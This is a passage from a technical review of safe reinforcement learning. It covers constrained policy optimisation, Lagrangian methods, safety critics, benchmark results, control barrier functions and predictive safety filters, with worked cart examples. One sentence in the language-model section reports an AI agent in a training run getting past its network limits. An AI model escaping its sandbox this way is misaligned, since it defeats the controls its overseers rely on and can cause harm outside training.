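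A smaller step size $\delta$ tightens the bound, but $\delta$ would have to be about 20,000 times smaller to cut the permitted excess from 140 to 1 with $\epsilon_c$ unchanged. In practice $\epsilon_c$ should also shrink when the policy changes less. If it shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt\delta$, making $\delta$ 140 times smaller is enough, but learning would still be much slower. CPO approximates an update that Achiam and colleagues prove keeps every policy within the budget if the first one is. They expect the exact update's steps to be too small in practice.

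*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO with a constraint based on Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a high cost using the cost's mean and variance. For example, a policy whose cost per episode has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5 exceeds 25 in at most 10% of episodes. A limit on the mean alone controls single episodes less closely. But the paper's bound on violations after an update has the same factor $(1-\gamma)^{-2}$, and according to the paper, neither its bounds nor CPO's include the error from estimating costs and advantages from samples.

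CPO did much better in experiments than its bound suggests. Across five combinations of robot and task, the cost moved to the limit and mostly stayed near it. With the smallest robot, it followed the limit almost exactly. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but went above and below it during training. The published cost curves are averages over 5 or 10 training runs, so they can hide violations in single runs. For most tasks, they also show a modified cost that includes a safety margin. In a separate comparison on the true cost, CPO was close to the limit even without the margin.

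Wendl and colleagues argue that methods which try to keep every policy within the budget scale well but often neglect which data the agent should collect to learn about its environment. As a result, these methods often lack a guarantee of finding the best policy unless episodes start from suitable states.

### Where the softness comes from

Several separate obstacles keep these methods from enforcing a hard constraint, and overcoming one of them leaves the others in place.

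The budget limits an average, so violations can add up over training. Some experiments by Stooke and colleagues ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes. At that length, a budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode would allow a million unsafe steps. A budget of zero would rule this out, and Wagner and colleagues used one for the ten existing algorithms they compared with their own. With a budget of zero, though, the plain Lagrangian update can never lower the multiplier, because costs are never negative. If violations still occur occasionally, the penalty keeps growing and may eventually outweigh any reward.

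The algorithm also has to estimate the average cost from samples. For their largest robot, Achiam and colleagues used batches of 50,000 steps, or 50 full-length episodes. Suppose one episode in 40 is unsafe at every step, so the true average cost is 25 per episode. A batch then has a 28% chance of containing no unsafe episodes, which gives an estimate of 0, and a 36% chance of containing exactly one, which gives an estimate of 20. Otherwise the estimate is 40 or more. So in almost two thirds of batches, the estimate is below a budget of 25 and the multiplier falls. If only one episode in 1,000 is unsafe, 95% of batches contain no unsafe episode. Larger batches reduce this error, but the agent then acts for longer before each correction.

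Constraint enforcement also lags behind the policy. A Lagrangian multiplier responds to costs that have already occurred. CPO predicts the effect of the next update, but uses data from the policy that the update will replace.

The last obstacle is that these learners discover what is dangerous by doing it, which would be true even with unlimited data and an instant response. If the cost is 0 on the rail and 1 beyond its end, an agent that has never left the rail has observed only zeros. Its estimates of the cost and of every cost advantage are then zero, so neither a multiplier nor CPO's constraint has any effect until the cart first goes over the end.

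Designers can reduce this problem by placing the constraint boundary short of the point where damage starts. If entering the last metre of the rail already counts as a violation, the agent can learn from violations that do no damage. The designers must know roughly where damage starts and how much warning the agent needs. A metre may be too little, because a cart at full speed can cross it before the next policy update. Choosing the margin therefore takes a much cruder form of the prior knowledge that control-theoretic methods need.

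Achiam and colleagues built their safety margin from data by training a small network to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. They added this probability to the cost, so a robot heading for an unsafe state incurs a cost before it gets there. But to learn to make these predictions, the network first needs examples of robots that entered unsafe states.

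### Safety critics

A safety critic takes this idea further. It is a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to a violation at any later time if the agent then continues with its current policy. Let $c(s)$ be 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere, and let an episode end at the first violation. The critic's estimate $Q(s,a)$ should then satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,c(s') + (1-c(s'))\,\gamma\, Q(s',a')\,\big],$$

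where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the next action. The algorithm adjusts the network until the two sides agree as closely as possible on the recorded transitions. In this way, the estimated danger spreads backwards from the crash to the states and actions that led to it. For the cart, a good critic would assign a high risk to arriving at the target at 2.5 metres per second, although the cart is still on the rail at that point.

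The agent can use the critic to check actions before it takes them, for instance by rejecting any with an estimated risk above 10%. This check happens at every step, whereas a Lagrangian penalty changes the policy only after a whole batch. The critic requires no model of the dynamics, so in principle it scales to large systems as well as the policy does.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024) counted constraint violations throughout training on four simulated systems: a pendulum (2 state variables), a cart-pole (4), a two-jointed arm (8) and a drone (12). SQRL, which uses a safety critic, had fewer violations than CPO and a Lagrangian method in most cases. A planning controller introduced in the paper had even fewer.

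The methods started from different data, so the comparison was uneven. Gronauer and colleagues deliberately collected data with violations to prepare SQRL's critic, while their own method needed only data from a safe controller. They point out that needing unsafe data can limit the use of such critics on real robots.

It is hard to train a safety critic without examples of violations. If the data contain none, a critic that outputs zero for every state and action fits the data perfectly. A simulator can supply violations, but its accuracy then limits the critic's.

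Rare dangers are hard to estimate, even when the data includes some accidents. If an agent has taken an action 1,000 times in similar states without an accident, the true risk may still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. To establish that the risk is below 0.1%, the agent would need about 3,000 attempts without an accident, and it would need that many for each meaningfully different kind of situation.

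The discount factor can also hide danger. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the critic's correct value for an action that is certain to cause a crash 46 steps later is just under 0.1, so a threshold of 10% allows the action. For a robot that acts 50 times a second, this crash is less than a second away. A discount factor closer to 1 gives more weight to distant dangers but makes the values harder to learn.

Finally, the agent selects for the critic's mistakes, because among actions with a good expected reward, those whose risk the critic underestimates most are the most likely to pass its check. The critic's estimates also become outdated when the policy changes, since they describe the old policy. A critic can therefore reduce accidents considerably, but its training does not guarantee any limit on how many remain.

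### From Safety Gym to current benchmarks

Until 2019, researchers compared these algorithms on different tasks and by different measures. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (Ray et al., 2019) is a suite of simulated environments for measuring progress towards agents that respect constraints while they train. In its 18 main environments, robots have to reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each episode has a new random layout, so the agent cannot memorise a safe path.

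They recommend three measures: the reward of the final policy, its cost, and the average cost over all of training, which they call the cost rate. Only the cost rate includes accidents during learning, though it is still an average.

Ray and colleagues were surprised that CPO performed poorly in Safety Gym compared with the simpler Lagrangian methods. CPO's theorem about each update did not make it the safer algorithm in practice. The 2017 paper, which Achiam also worked on, had found the opposite. Its tasks had fixed boundaries or only a few objects, whereas Safety Gym has denser and more varied hazards, so CPO's local predictions may have been less accurate there.

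A more basic objection to constraints is that someone has to write the cost function, and an error in it can make the agent unsafe. Constraints may therefore only move the problem of specifying the right behaviour into the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that an algorithm can learn a cost function from human judgements, as it can a reward function. They also conjecture that prohibitions transfer between tasks better than goals do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies to a robot whatever it is assembling.

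Safety Gymnasium and CRAX have since taken over as benchmarks. In *CRAX*, a Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, had the best safety record of all the baselines. It was the only baseline to keep the cost below 25 in every environment on the two harder of the three difficulty levels.

*SteinGate* (2026) reports worse results for the Lagrangian baselines it tested. On Safety Gymnasium tasks, their costs stayed above the limit for long periods of training. CPO's costs stayed close to the limit or above it, and a variant with an extra projection step also exceeded it noticeably. The two papers need not contradict each other, because an algorithm can exceed the limit for much of its training and still finish below 25, and the tasks and settings also differ. For safe exploration, costs during training are more relevant than final costs.

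*SGPC* (2026) introduces a method for off-policy algorithms, which reuse data from earlier policies, and compares it with several others. The table gives the average return and cost after training on four simulated robots. In their usual versions, the hopper, walker and ant have 11, 17 and 27 observed variables, and their constraint is a speed limit. The point robot must reach goals while avoiding hazards.

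| Method | Hopper, return / cost | Walker, return / cost | Ant, return / cost | Point robot, return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 with a Lagrangian multiplier | 966 / 390 | 2,270 / 7.5 | 1,267 / 10.9 | 22.7 / 4.1 |
| SAC with a PID multiplier | 824 / 58 | 839 / 12.8 | 1,263 / 6.8 | 11.4 / 2.9 |
| CVPO | 698 / 2.0 | 1,287 / 3.4 | 1,972 / 4.2 | 25.8 / 7.3 |
| SAC with SGPC | 1,046 / 0 | 2,601 / 0.1 | 2,829 / 0.6 | 18.7 / 1.8 |

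The hopper, the smallest of the three legged robots, had by far the highest cost. So a model-free method can violate constraints even when the state dimension is small, and it can still learn when the dimension is large. Results also varied widely. For the ant, the TD3 variant's return was 1,267 with a standard deviation of 1,233, and the SAC variant with a PID multiplier had a standard deviation larger than its mean.

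On the legged robots, SGPC has close to zero cost and the highest returns in the table. It is again the safest method on the point robot, but CVPO gets more reward there. These results come from the paper that proposed SGPC, and they cover only trained policies, so they don't count violations during training.

### Language models

Researchers have also applied the Lagrangian method to language models, with cost functions learned from human judgements, as Ray and colleagues had suggested. In Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, people compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One network learns a reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learns a cost from the harmlessness comparisons. The algorithm then trains the language model to maximise the reward, while a multiplier rises whenever the average cost exceeds the budget.

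Because the average is taken over prompts, very harmless answers to some prompts can make up for a harmful answer to another. Rectified Policy Optimization, a 2024 successor, prevents this by penalising the excess on each prompt separately, but the penalty still only discourages harmful answers.

Agents that use tools can also do harm outside the training environment while they are still learning. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past its network limits. The company also called for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, before frontier training runs continue.

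## Safety filters that correct the learner's actions

A safety filter is a component that checks each action before it reaches the machine. The learner proposes an action $a^{\mathrm L}_t$, and the filter applies the closest action that it can certify as safe:

$$a_t = \arg\min_{a}\ \|a - a^{\mathrm L}_t\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a \in \mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}(s_t).$$

The set $\mathcal{U}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ contains the actions that the filter can certify in state $s$. If the learner's proposed action is in this set, the filter leaves it unchanged. Filters differ mainly in how they determine the set and how far ahead they look.

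### Separating the learner's size from the filter's

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) treats the machine and its filter as a single system without constraints, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can control. The safety guarantee holds for any policy, including a random policy at the start of training, a network with millions of parameters, or a student driver, which is one of the paper's examples. The filter's problem is also easier than the learner's, because the filter only has to keep the system safe, not perform the task well.

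The learner can have many more inputs than the safety filter. A delivery robot may steer using a camera image with 100,000 pixels, while its filter uses only the robot's speed and its distance to the nearest wall. This works if the robot can measure those two quantities reliably and if they determine whether it will crash. For other constraints, the filter needs nearly the whole state. For example, whether a humanoid robot falls over depends on all its major joints.

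The certificate still applies only to the filter's model. If the model overestimates the braking force, the filter will let a fatal action through, however good the policy is. The conditions for MPC proofs, such as a safe starting region and trustworthy error bars, also apply to any filter said to provide the same guarantee.

### The safety layer: one step ahead

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a filter that looks a single step ahead. It watches a few safety signals $\bar c_i(s)$, such as the temperature in a data centre, each of which must stay below a limit $C_i$. A neural network $g_i$ takes the state as input and predicts how strongly each component of the action will change the signal:

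$$\bar c_i(s_{t+1}) \approx \bar c_i(s_t) + g_i(s_t)^{\mathsf T} a_t.$$

The filter's network learns from recorded transitions before reinforcement learning starts. Dalal and colleagues collected these transitions in 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Each episode ended at a time limit or a violation, so collecting the data could itself cause violations. In a real plant, Dalal and colleagues expect a cautious emergency controller to take over when a violation occurs.

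Because the prediction is linear in the action, finding the nearest acceptable action is a simple geometric projection. If at most one limit gets in the way at a time, the solution is

$$\lambda_i = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{g_i^{\mathsf T} a^{\mathrm L} + \bar c_i - C_i}{g_i^{\mathsf T} g_i}\right\}, \qquad a = a^{\mathrm L} - \lambda_{j}\, g_{j},$$

where $j$ is the signal with the largest $\lambda_i$.

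Suppose a server room is at 26.5 degrees, the limit is 27, and each action changes the computing load and the fan speed. The network outputs $g = (0.8, -0.6)$, so more load heats the room and more fan speed cools it. The learner proposes $(1, -0.5)$, or more load and a slower fan. The predicted temperature is $26.5 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 27.6$, which is 0.6 too high. Since $g^{\mathsf T} g = 1$, the multiplier is 0.6, and the corrected action is $(0.52, -0.14)$. The room would then reach exactly 27 degrees.

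The calculation takes a few lines of code and almost no time, but the formula ignores the limits on the action itself. With a single action and $g = 0.1$, removing an excess of 0.6 requires a correction of 6, which may be more than the machine can deliver. If two safety limits matter at once, correcting for one can violate the other. Dalal and colleagues found no such problems near corners in their tasks. Where problems do arise, they suggest replacing the two distances with a single signal, the smaller of the two.

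Predicting only one step ahead is not enough for the cart example from the earlier sections. The cart's rail ends at 3, it receives a command every 0.1 seconds, and full force changes its speed by 0.5 metres per second per step. Suppose it is at 2.0, moving right at 2.5 metres per second, and the learner keeps proposing full force to the right. A filter that predicts one step ahead perfectly accepts three pushes, because the cart is still on the rail after each of them. The cart is then at 2.975, moving at 4 metres per second. The filter rejects the fourth push, but even full braking takes the cart to 3.35 in the next step. If the filter had braked from the start, the cart would have stopped at about 2.63.

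The linear formula is also less accurate than this perfect prediction. When the action is zero, it always predicts that the signal will stay the same, but a cart moving at 2.5 metres per second travels 0.25 metres per step with the motor off.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that actions can have long-term effects, and restrict their method to physical systems where a correction over one or a few steps is enough. They leave some slack in the limits to allow for inertia. For the cart, the slack has to cover the braking distance of 1.6 metres at 4 metres per second. The target at 2.6 would then be out of bounds.

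The safety layer's developers reported no violations during training in simulated tasks where an object had to stay inside a bounded region. Gronauer and colleagues got less favourable results in their four tasks, where the layer matched their own planning filter only on the drone. They had pre-trained the layer on data that deliberately included violations.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function (CBF) builds the braking distance into the constraint itself. It is a function $h(s)$ that is non-negative on a safe set and negative outside it. For a system that moves according to $\dot s = f(s,a)$, the filter accepts only actions that satisfy

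$$\nabla h(s) \cdot f(s,a) \ \ge\ -\kappa\, h(s),$$

with a constant $\kappa > 0$. The left-hand side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Deep inside the safe set, $h$ may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. Even if the learner always uses the full allowance, $h$ only shrinks like $e^{-\kappa t}$ and never becomes negative. For $h$ to qualify as a CBF, every state in the safe set must have at least one action in $\mathcal U$ that satisfies the inequality.

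The dynamics of many machines are linear in the action, $\dot s = p(s) + q(s)\,a$. The filter then solves

$$\min_{a \in \mathcal{U}}\ \|a - a^{\mathrm L}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(s)\cdot\big(p(s) + q(s)\,a\big) \ge -\kappa\, h(s).$$

With linear limits on the action, this is a quadratic program (a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints), which a computer can solve very quickly. The term $p(s)$, which the safety layer's formula leaves out, describes what the system does with the motor off.

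For a cart moving right at velocity $v$, with an acceleration $a$ between −5 and 5, a suitable function is the distance that would be left after full braking:

$$h = 3 - x - \frac{v^2}{10}.$$

This is the value function that the Hamilton–Jacobi calculation gave for the same cart. Its rate of change is $-v - va/5$, so the inequality becomes

$$a \le 5\left(\frac{\kappa h}{v} - 1\right).$$

When the cart is at position 2.0 and moving at 2 metres per second, $h$ is 0.6. With $\kappa = 1$, it must brake at 3.5 metres per second squared or more, even though it could brake later and still stop in time, while with $\kappa = 5$ it may still accelerate at up to 2.5. A large $\kappa$ makes the filter intervene late and sharply. At the boundary, where $h = 0$, the filter requires a deceleration of 5, which is the motor's maximum. The inequality assumes continuous control, so a filter that acts only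 ten times a second needs an additional margin.

The filter can be left without any allowed action if its function doesn't account for the motor's limits. Suppose the designers choose $h = 3 - x - 0.2\,v$, which requires the cart to stay at least 0.2 seconds from the end of the rail. The inequality then becomes $a \le 5(\kappa h - v)$. If the cart is at 2.4 and moving at 3 metres per second, $h$ is zero, so the state counts as safe. But the filter requires a deceleration of 15, and the motor can deliver only 5. The quadratic program has no solution, and the cart needs 0.9 metres to stop but has only 0.6. The same function would work with a strong enough motor.

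Constraints can also conflict. For the cart-pole, suppose one barrier function keeps the cart on the rail and another keeps the pole upright. When the cart approaches the right end with the pole leaning right, staying on the rail requires a push to the left, but catching the pole requires a push to the right. No push satisfies both inequalities, even though each can be satisfied alone. A valid CBF for the whole system must exclude such states from its safe set.

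The safe set of a valid control barrier function (CBF) is control-invariant, so finding the function is as hard as finding such a set. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, note that CBFs become harder to find as the dimension of the system grows. Solving the quadratic program that corrects the learner's action still takes little computation.

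A neural network can take the place of a formula. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) applies this approach to a robot hand that turns objects and must not drop them. A critic $Q$ estimates how safe each action is, and the filter accepts an action if

$$Q(s,a) \ge \beta\, Q\big(s, \pi_{\text{safe}}(s)\big), \qquad 0 \le \beta < 1.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ is a learned fallback policy. If the fallback action scores 0.8 and $\beta$ is 0.5, any action scoring at least 0.4 passes. A larger $\beta$ makes the filter intervene earlier. If the proposed action fails this test, the filter searches for an acceptable compromise between it and the fallback action. As long as the fallback's score is not negative, the fallback action passes, so the filter has an action to apply. The critic outputs a distribution of scores, and the filter can be more cautious by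 averaging over the worst part of it. This approach makes filters practical for a machine as complicated as a hand, but the inequality now constrains an estimate that has not been proven correct.

Learned filters can still behave sensibly. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained filter for a cart-pole allows almost any push while the pole is nearly upright and slow. As the angle and speeds grow, the filter allows a narrower range of pushes, and eventually only pushes in one direction.

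### The predictive safety filter

A predictive safety filter accepts an action if it can find a plan that starts with this action and ends in a known safe set, called the terminal set. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), an overview of the field, compares this filter with the alternatives by how they represent the full set of safe states. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the set explicitly, a CBF describes it by a function, and a predictive filter represents it implicitly, as the states from which such a plan exists. The terminal set can be small and simple, and planning extends the region from which the system can reach it. A predictive filter needs less computation beforehand but more at every step.

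With a perfect model, Wabersich and Zeilinger solve

$$\min_{a_{0|t},\dots,a_{T-1|t}} \ \|a^{\mathrm L}_t - a_{0|t}\|$$

subject to the constraints of the ordinary MPC problem, including the terminal set, and one more: every planned pair $(s_{k|t}, a_{k|t})$ must lie in $\mathcal{Z}_{\text{c}}$, the region in which the designers trust the model. The objective has changed from earning reward to staying close to the learner's proposal, but the argument for safety carries over.

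Let the terminal set contain all states in which the cart stands still on the rail. The cart is at 2.6, moving right at 1.5 metres per second, and the learner proposes full force to the right. With a horizon of $T = 4$, the filter allows no acceleration, because only three steps remain for braking after the first. With $T = 5$, it allows an acceleration of 0.625, an eighth of the proposed value, and the plan then brakes for four steps and stops exactly at the end of the rail. A longer horizon would not allow more acceleration, because the length of the rail is now the limit.

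As in SafeMPC, the planning problem can have a solution at one step and none at the next. Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter then solves the problem again with a horizon one step shorter, and shortens it further after each failure. The rest of the last successful plan always satisfies this shorter problem, so a solution exists, and the filter can still choose the one closest to the learner's proposed action instead of simply executing the old plan. Once the horizon reaches zero, the system is in the terminal set, and the backup controller takes over.

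When the model is uncertain, the filter plans with its best estimate and keeps a growing distance from the limits. If each limit has the form $H s \le 1$, the plan must satisfy

$$H s_{k|t} \le 1 - \epsilon_k, \qquad \epsilon_k = \epsilon\, \frac{1 - \sqrt{\rho}^{\,k}}{1 - \sqrt{\rho}}.$$

The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, describes how well feedback can correct deviations from a plan. If a controller halves the distance to the planned path at every step, $\rho$ is 0.25, and the margin never exceeds $2\epsilon$. Such a controller must exist, but the filter can work without being given it. This avoids the chains of ellipsoids based on Lipschitz constants, which can become far too large.

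The filter also keeps plans out of regions where the model is too uncertain. At every planned state and action, the set of plausible model errors must fit inside a permitted set, which shrinks along the plan.

The main theorem assumes that the designers know a safe terminal set and a controller for it, that deviations from a plan can be corrected as described, that the stated error sets change smoothly with the state and action, and that, with probability $p$, these sets contain the real errors at all times. Then for every $\epsilon > 0$ there is a size $\hat e > 0$ such that, if the permitted errors are no larger than $\hat e$ and the first planning problem has a solution, the system stays within its limits forever with probability at least $p$. This is a joint guarantee over the whole run, like that of SafeMPC.

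The theorem shows that a suitable $\hat e$ exists but does not give its value. Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest lowering $\hat e$ until the filter succeeds in a large number of simulations with random models and starting states, so in practice the guarantee depends partly on simulated tests.

One test of the filter used a simulated pendulum with two state variables. The learner had to swing it from hanging at 0 degrees to upright at 180 degrees without passing 185. Every plan had to end with the pendulum hanging nearly still, within 30 degrees of the bottom. At first, the model covered little beyond the region near the bottom. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds, the pendulum reached the upright position without a violation, and the filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same learner broke the limits.

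This test used $\rho = 0.99$, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and a horizon of 20 steps. By the formula above, the limits at the end of each plan were 38% tighter than the real ones. With a horizon of 58 steps, the margin would exceed 100% and leave the plan no room. Correcting errors slowly therefore restricts how far ahead such a filter can plan, as growing ellipsoids do in SafeMPC.

### Predictive filters with neural network models

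The pendulum's model was a regression on nine hand-picked terms for each state variable. For larger systems, designers would prefer neural networks, which can learn complicated dynamics from large amounts of data.

X-MPSC, the planning filter of Gronauer and colleagues, uses an ensemble of five networks trained on the same kind of data, whose predictions can differ where data are scarce. Each network predicts the next state and the spread of the noise, producing its own chain of ellipsoids. The filter accepts an action only if all five chains stay within the limits and end in the terminal set. A larger ensemble led to fewer violations in their pendulum tests, but it is also more restrictive because one network's error can block a safe action.

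The learner needs 8,000 samples from a safe but conservative controller before it starts, which takes less than three minutes at 50 steps per second. The terminal set then grows during training. It is the convex hull (the smallest convex shape containing a set of points) of all states from which the filter had found a plan by a somewhat earlier stage of training. A convex hull can include states that the system has never visited and from which it cannot return to safety.

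Gronauer and colleagues give an induction argument much like SafeMPC's. It requires that the real state always lie in at least one of the predicted ellipsoids or between them. They call an accurate model a very strong assumption. No theorem guarantees the error bars of an ensemble of networks, unlike those of a Gaussian process. The ellipsoids also omit the error from linearizing the dynamics around the plan. Even if the noise followed the predicted normal distribution, an ellipsoid with the network's covariance as its shape matrix would contain the next state only 39% of the time with two state variables and 9% of the time with four.

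The filter still reduced accidents, as the earlier comparison with CPO and SQRL showed. Adding a physical model whose parameters were wrong by 20% cut violations by about another factor of ten, to none for the pendulum and nearly none for the drone. The cart-pole remained difficult because its upright position is unstable, and the growing terminal set soon included states from which the controller could not yet recover.

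Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that X-MPSC fails mainly because its planner exploits errors in the model. A plan can look safe only because the networks are wrong about the region it passes through. Their own filter, UPSi, therefore treats two kinds of uncertainty separately. One is the noise in the system, with variance $\bar\Sigma$, and the other is the disagreement between the networks, with variance $\hat\Sigma$. The filter computes

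$$G = \bar\Sigma\,(\bar\Sigma + \hat\Sigma)^{-1}$$

and averages it over the state variables, which gives a number between 0 and 1. With a noise variance of 0.01 and a disagreement of 0.001 in a single variable, it is 0.91. If the disagreement grows to 0.01, it falls to 0.5. The filter allows plans only where this number exceeds a threshold, such as 0.9.

Inside this region, UPSi's chain of ellipsoids accounts for both the noise and the linearization error. The first theorem states that the ellipsoids contain every state the system can reach. It assumes that the networks' combined prediction has negligible bias wherever the networks agree, that the networks do not underestimate the noise, and that the designers know the relevant smoothness constants. The second theorem establishes recursive feasibility if the trusted region never shrinks, a controller can keep the ellipsoids small inside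 the terminal set, and each new chain fits inside the previous one.

The geometry and the induction therefore still hold when networks replace Gaussian processes, but the error bars are no longer guaranteed to be right. Five networks trained on the same data can make similar predictions that are all wrong, particularly about events missing from the data, such as the first contact with a wall.

To test the first theorem, Frauenknecht and colleagues simulated a cart-pole 100,000 times from one starting state, with known constants and a well-trained ensemble. The predicted ellipsoids consistently contained the simulated states. For the learning experiments, they simplified the filter by leaving out the linearisation error and the feedback rules, and by checking agreement between the networks only along the centre of the plan. They acknowledge that these changes break the formal guarantees.

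The simplified filter still had fewer violations than X-MPSC, most clearly on the cart-pole and drone, and the learner earned about as much reward as it did without a filter. Both papers plot total violations. The table instead counts the training steps at which each filter found no plan. These steps are not necessarily violations, since a stored plan may still keep the system safe.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
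|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Steps without a plan, X-MPSC | 142 (0.56%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 664 (0.65%) |
| Steps without a plan, UPSi | 11 (0.04%) | 382 (0.75%) | 430 (0.42%) |
| Seconds per optimisation, X-MPSC | 0.25–0.96 | 0.41–9.1 | 4.7–37 |
| Seconds per optimisation, UPSi | 0.04–0.10 | 0.27–1.7 | 10–26 |

In evaluation, UPSi changed between 81% and 100% of the drone's actions, though many of the changes may have been small. The ellipsoids were less conservative than the theory requires. Frauenknecht and colleagues tuned the ellipsoids' size for each task, and for the drone the chosen size corresponded to only 40% of the predicted distribution.

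Computing time is the more immediate obstacle for large systems. A drone that needs 50 commands per second leaves 0.02 seconds for each, and UPSi took at least 500 times as long. Gronauer and colleagues report that their filter's computation grows with the cube of the horizon, and also with the cube of the combined number of states, actions and constraints. They therefore kept their networks to 20 neurons per layer. A learner's policy network may have hundreds per layer, so the filter's model can be smaller than the policy, even though the filter is the part meant to guarantee safety.

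### Computing the allowed actions in advance

Designers can avoid online optimisation by computing the allowed actions in advance. Schäfer and colleagues (2026) compute the set of feasible state-action pairs offline for a testbed with one degree of freedom. With such a set, a filter can look up the actions allowed in the current state and take the one nearest to the learner's proposed action. For the cart at 2.6 metres, moving at 1.5 metres per second, the allowed actions would range from −5 to 0.625, the same range that the predictive filter finds by planning.

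A mechanical system with one degree of freedom has a position, a velocity and usually one action. A grid with 100 points for each has a million cells, which any computer can store. An equally fine grid for the drone, with 12 state variables and 4 actions, would have $10^{32}$ cells. Computing in advance removes the delay during operation but brings back the exponential growth that predictive filters avoid.

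### When the filter finds no safe action

A filter can fail to find an acceptable action because a gust of wind is stronger than the designers allowed for, the model changes after an update, or the solver misses a solution that exists. A stored plan helps only if the system is still on the plan's predicted path.

The filters with neural networks use cruder remedies once the stored plan runs out. X-MPSC replaces the limits with heavy penalties once the number of consecutive solver failures reaches the horizon length. UPSi also uses penalties, but when it has no stored action left, it applies the learner's proposal unfiltered. By then, its terminal set has grown beyond the region where the original safe controller works, so that controller may no longer be a valid fallback.

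A predictive control barrier function gives a more principled way back. The filter solves two problems at every step. The first finds out how little the limits have to give way. It adds slack variables $\xi_k \ge 0$ to the limits and makes them as small as possible:

$$\Phi(s_t) = \min\ \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \|\xi_k\| + w\,\xi_T$$

subject to

$$H s_{k|t} \le b_k + \xi_k, \qquad h_{\text{f}}(s_{T|t}) \ge -\xi_T,$$

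along with the model and the limits on actions, which stay hard. The bounds $b_k$ become slightly tighter along the plan, $h_{\text{f}}$ is an ordinary CBF for the terminal set, and $w$ is a large weight. The second problem fixes the slack at these values and finds the action closest to the learner's proposal.

If a plan without slack exists, $\Phi$ is zero and the method works like an ordinary predictive filter. Otherwise, $\Phi$ measures how far the system is from safety. After each step, the filter can reuse the rest of its plan. The bounds on those planned states are then slightly looser, so the states need less slack. If $h_{\text{f}}$ remains a valid CBF in some region around the terminal set and $w$ is large enough, $\Phi$ therefore falls towards zero, and the system returns to the states from which a safe plan exists. $-\Phi$ is itself a CBF, although the filter can evaluate it only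 by solving an optimisation problem.

Suppose a shove leaves the cart at 2.6, moving at 2.2 metres per second towards the limit at 3.0. Even full braking takes it about 8 centimetres past the limit. An ordinary filter has no solution here and so gives no basis for choosing braking over accelerating, whereas adding slack makes braking clearly better. The cart can then stop and return if the limit is a warning line, but it falls off if the limit is the physical end of the rail. Recovery is therefore useful for limits that a system can survive crossing briefly, such as a temperature or speed limit.

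This proof again assumes an accurate model, and the filter has to solve two optimisation problems instead of one. For high-dimensional systems, *FAITH* (2026) replaces the optimisation with a single pass through a neural network that takes the state and the proposed action and outputs a correction. Training penalises large corrections and, with increasing weight, actions that a safety critic rejects. The network always returns an action, even in states where the critic would reject every option. The action is safe only to the extent that both the critic and the correction network have learned their tasks well.

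## How correcting actions changes what the agent learns

A safety filter can reduce performance in two ways. It may reject safe actions, or it may replace unsafe actions with poor substitutes. The second loss can occur even if the filter identifies unsafe actions perfectly, and its size depends on whether the agent learned with the filter in place.

### A filter that leaves the agent stuck

Koller and colleagues illustrate the problem using an agent that starts at 0 and moves along the integers. At each step it can move one place left, stay, or move one place right. It earns a reward of 2 for each step spent at −1, 1 for each step at 1, and nothing elsewhere. Negative positions are forbidden.

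An agent that ignores the constraint proposes going left. The filter can choose between staying and going right, and it picks staying because that is closer to the proposal. The agent is then in the same state, so it makes the same proposal and gets the same correction. It stays at 0 forever and earns nothing, although going right would have earned 1 at every step.

To avoid this problem, Koller and colleagues designed SafeMPC to make two plans at once that share their first action. This can still fail in the example if the performance plan can ignore the constraint after that action. Over three steps, waiting at 0 and then spending two steps at −1 would earn a reward of 4, while going right and staying there would earn 3. The agent therefore waits, and at the next step it waits again. Their formulation also lets the plans share more than one action, and sharing all three would solve the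 problem.

Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, describe the same problem for continuous actions. As an invented example, take a drone whose two rotors need equal thrust to keep it level, and suppose that the value of an action is

$$q(a_1, a_2) = -(a_1 - 2)^2 - 4\,(a_1 - a_2)^2.$$

Without a constraint, the best action is (2, 2). If safety requires $a_1 \le 1$, the nearest safe action is (1, 2), which tilts the drone and has a value of −5. The best safe action is (1, 1), with a value of −1.

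For methods that learn action values, Gros and colleagues propose skipping the projection and choosing the safe action with the best value. They prove that this gives the best safe policy if the learned values are exact for all safe actions. The values must also account for later actions being restricted to safe ones, so the learning rule must include that restriction.

### Treating the filter as part of the environment

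In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that a safety filter need not reduce the performance an agent eventually reaches. They treat the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns what happens after each action it proposes, including any correction.

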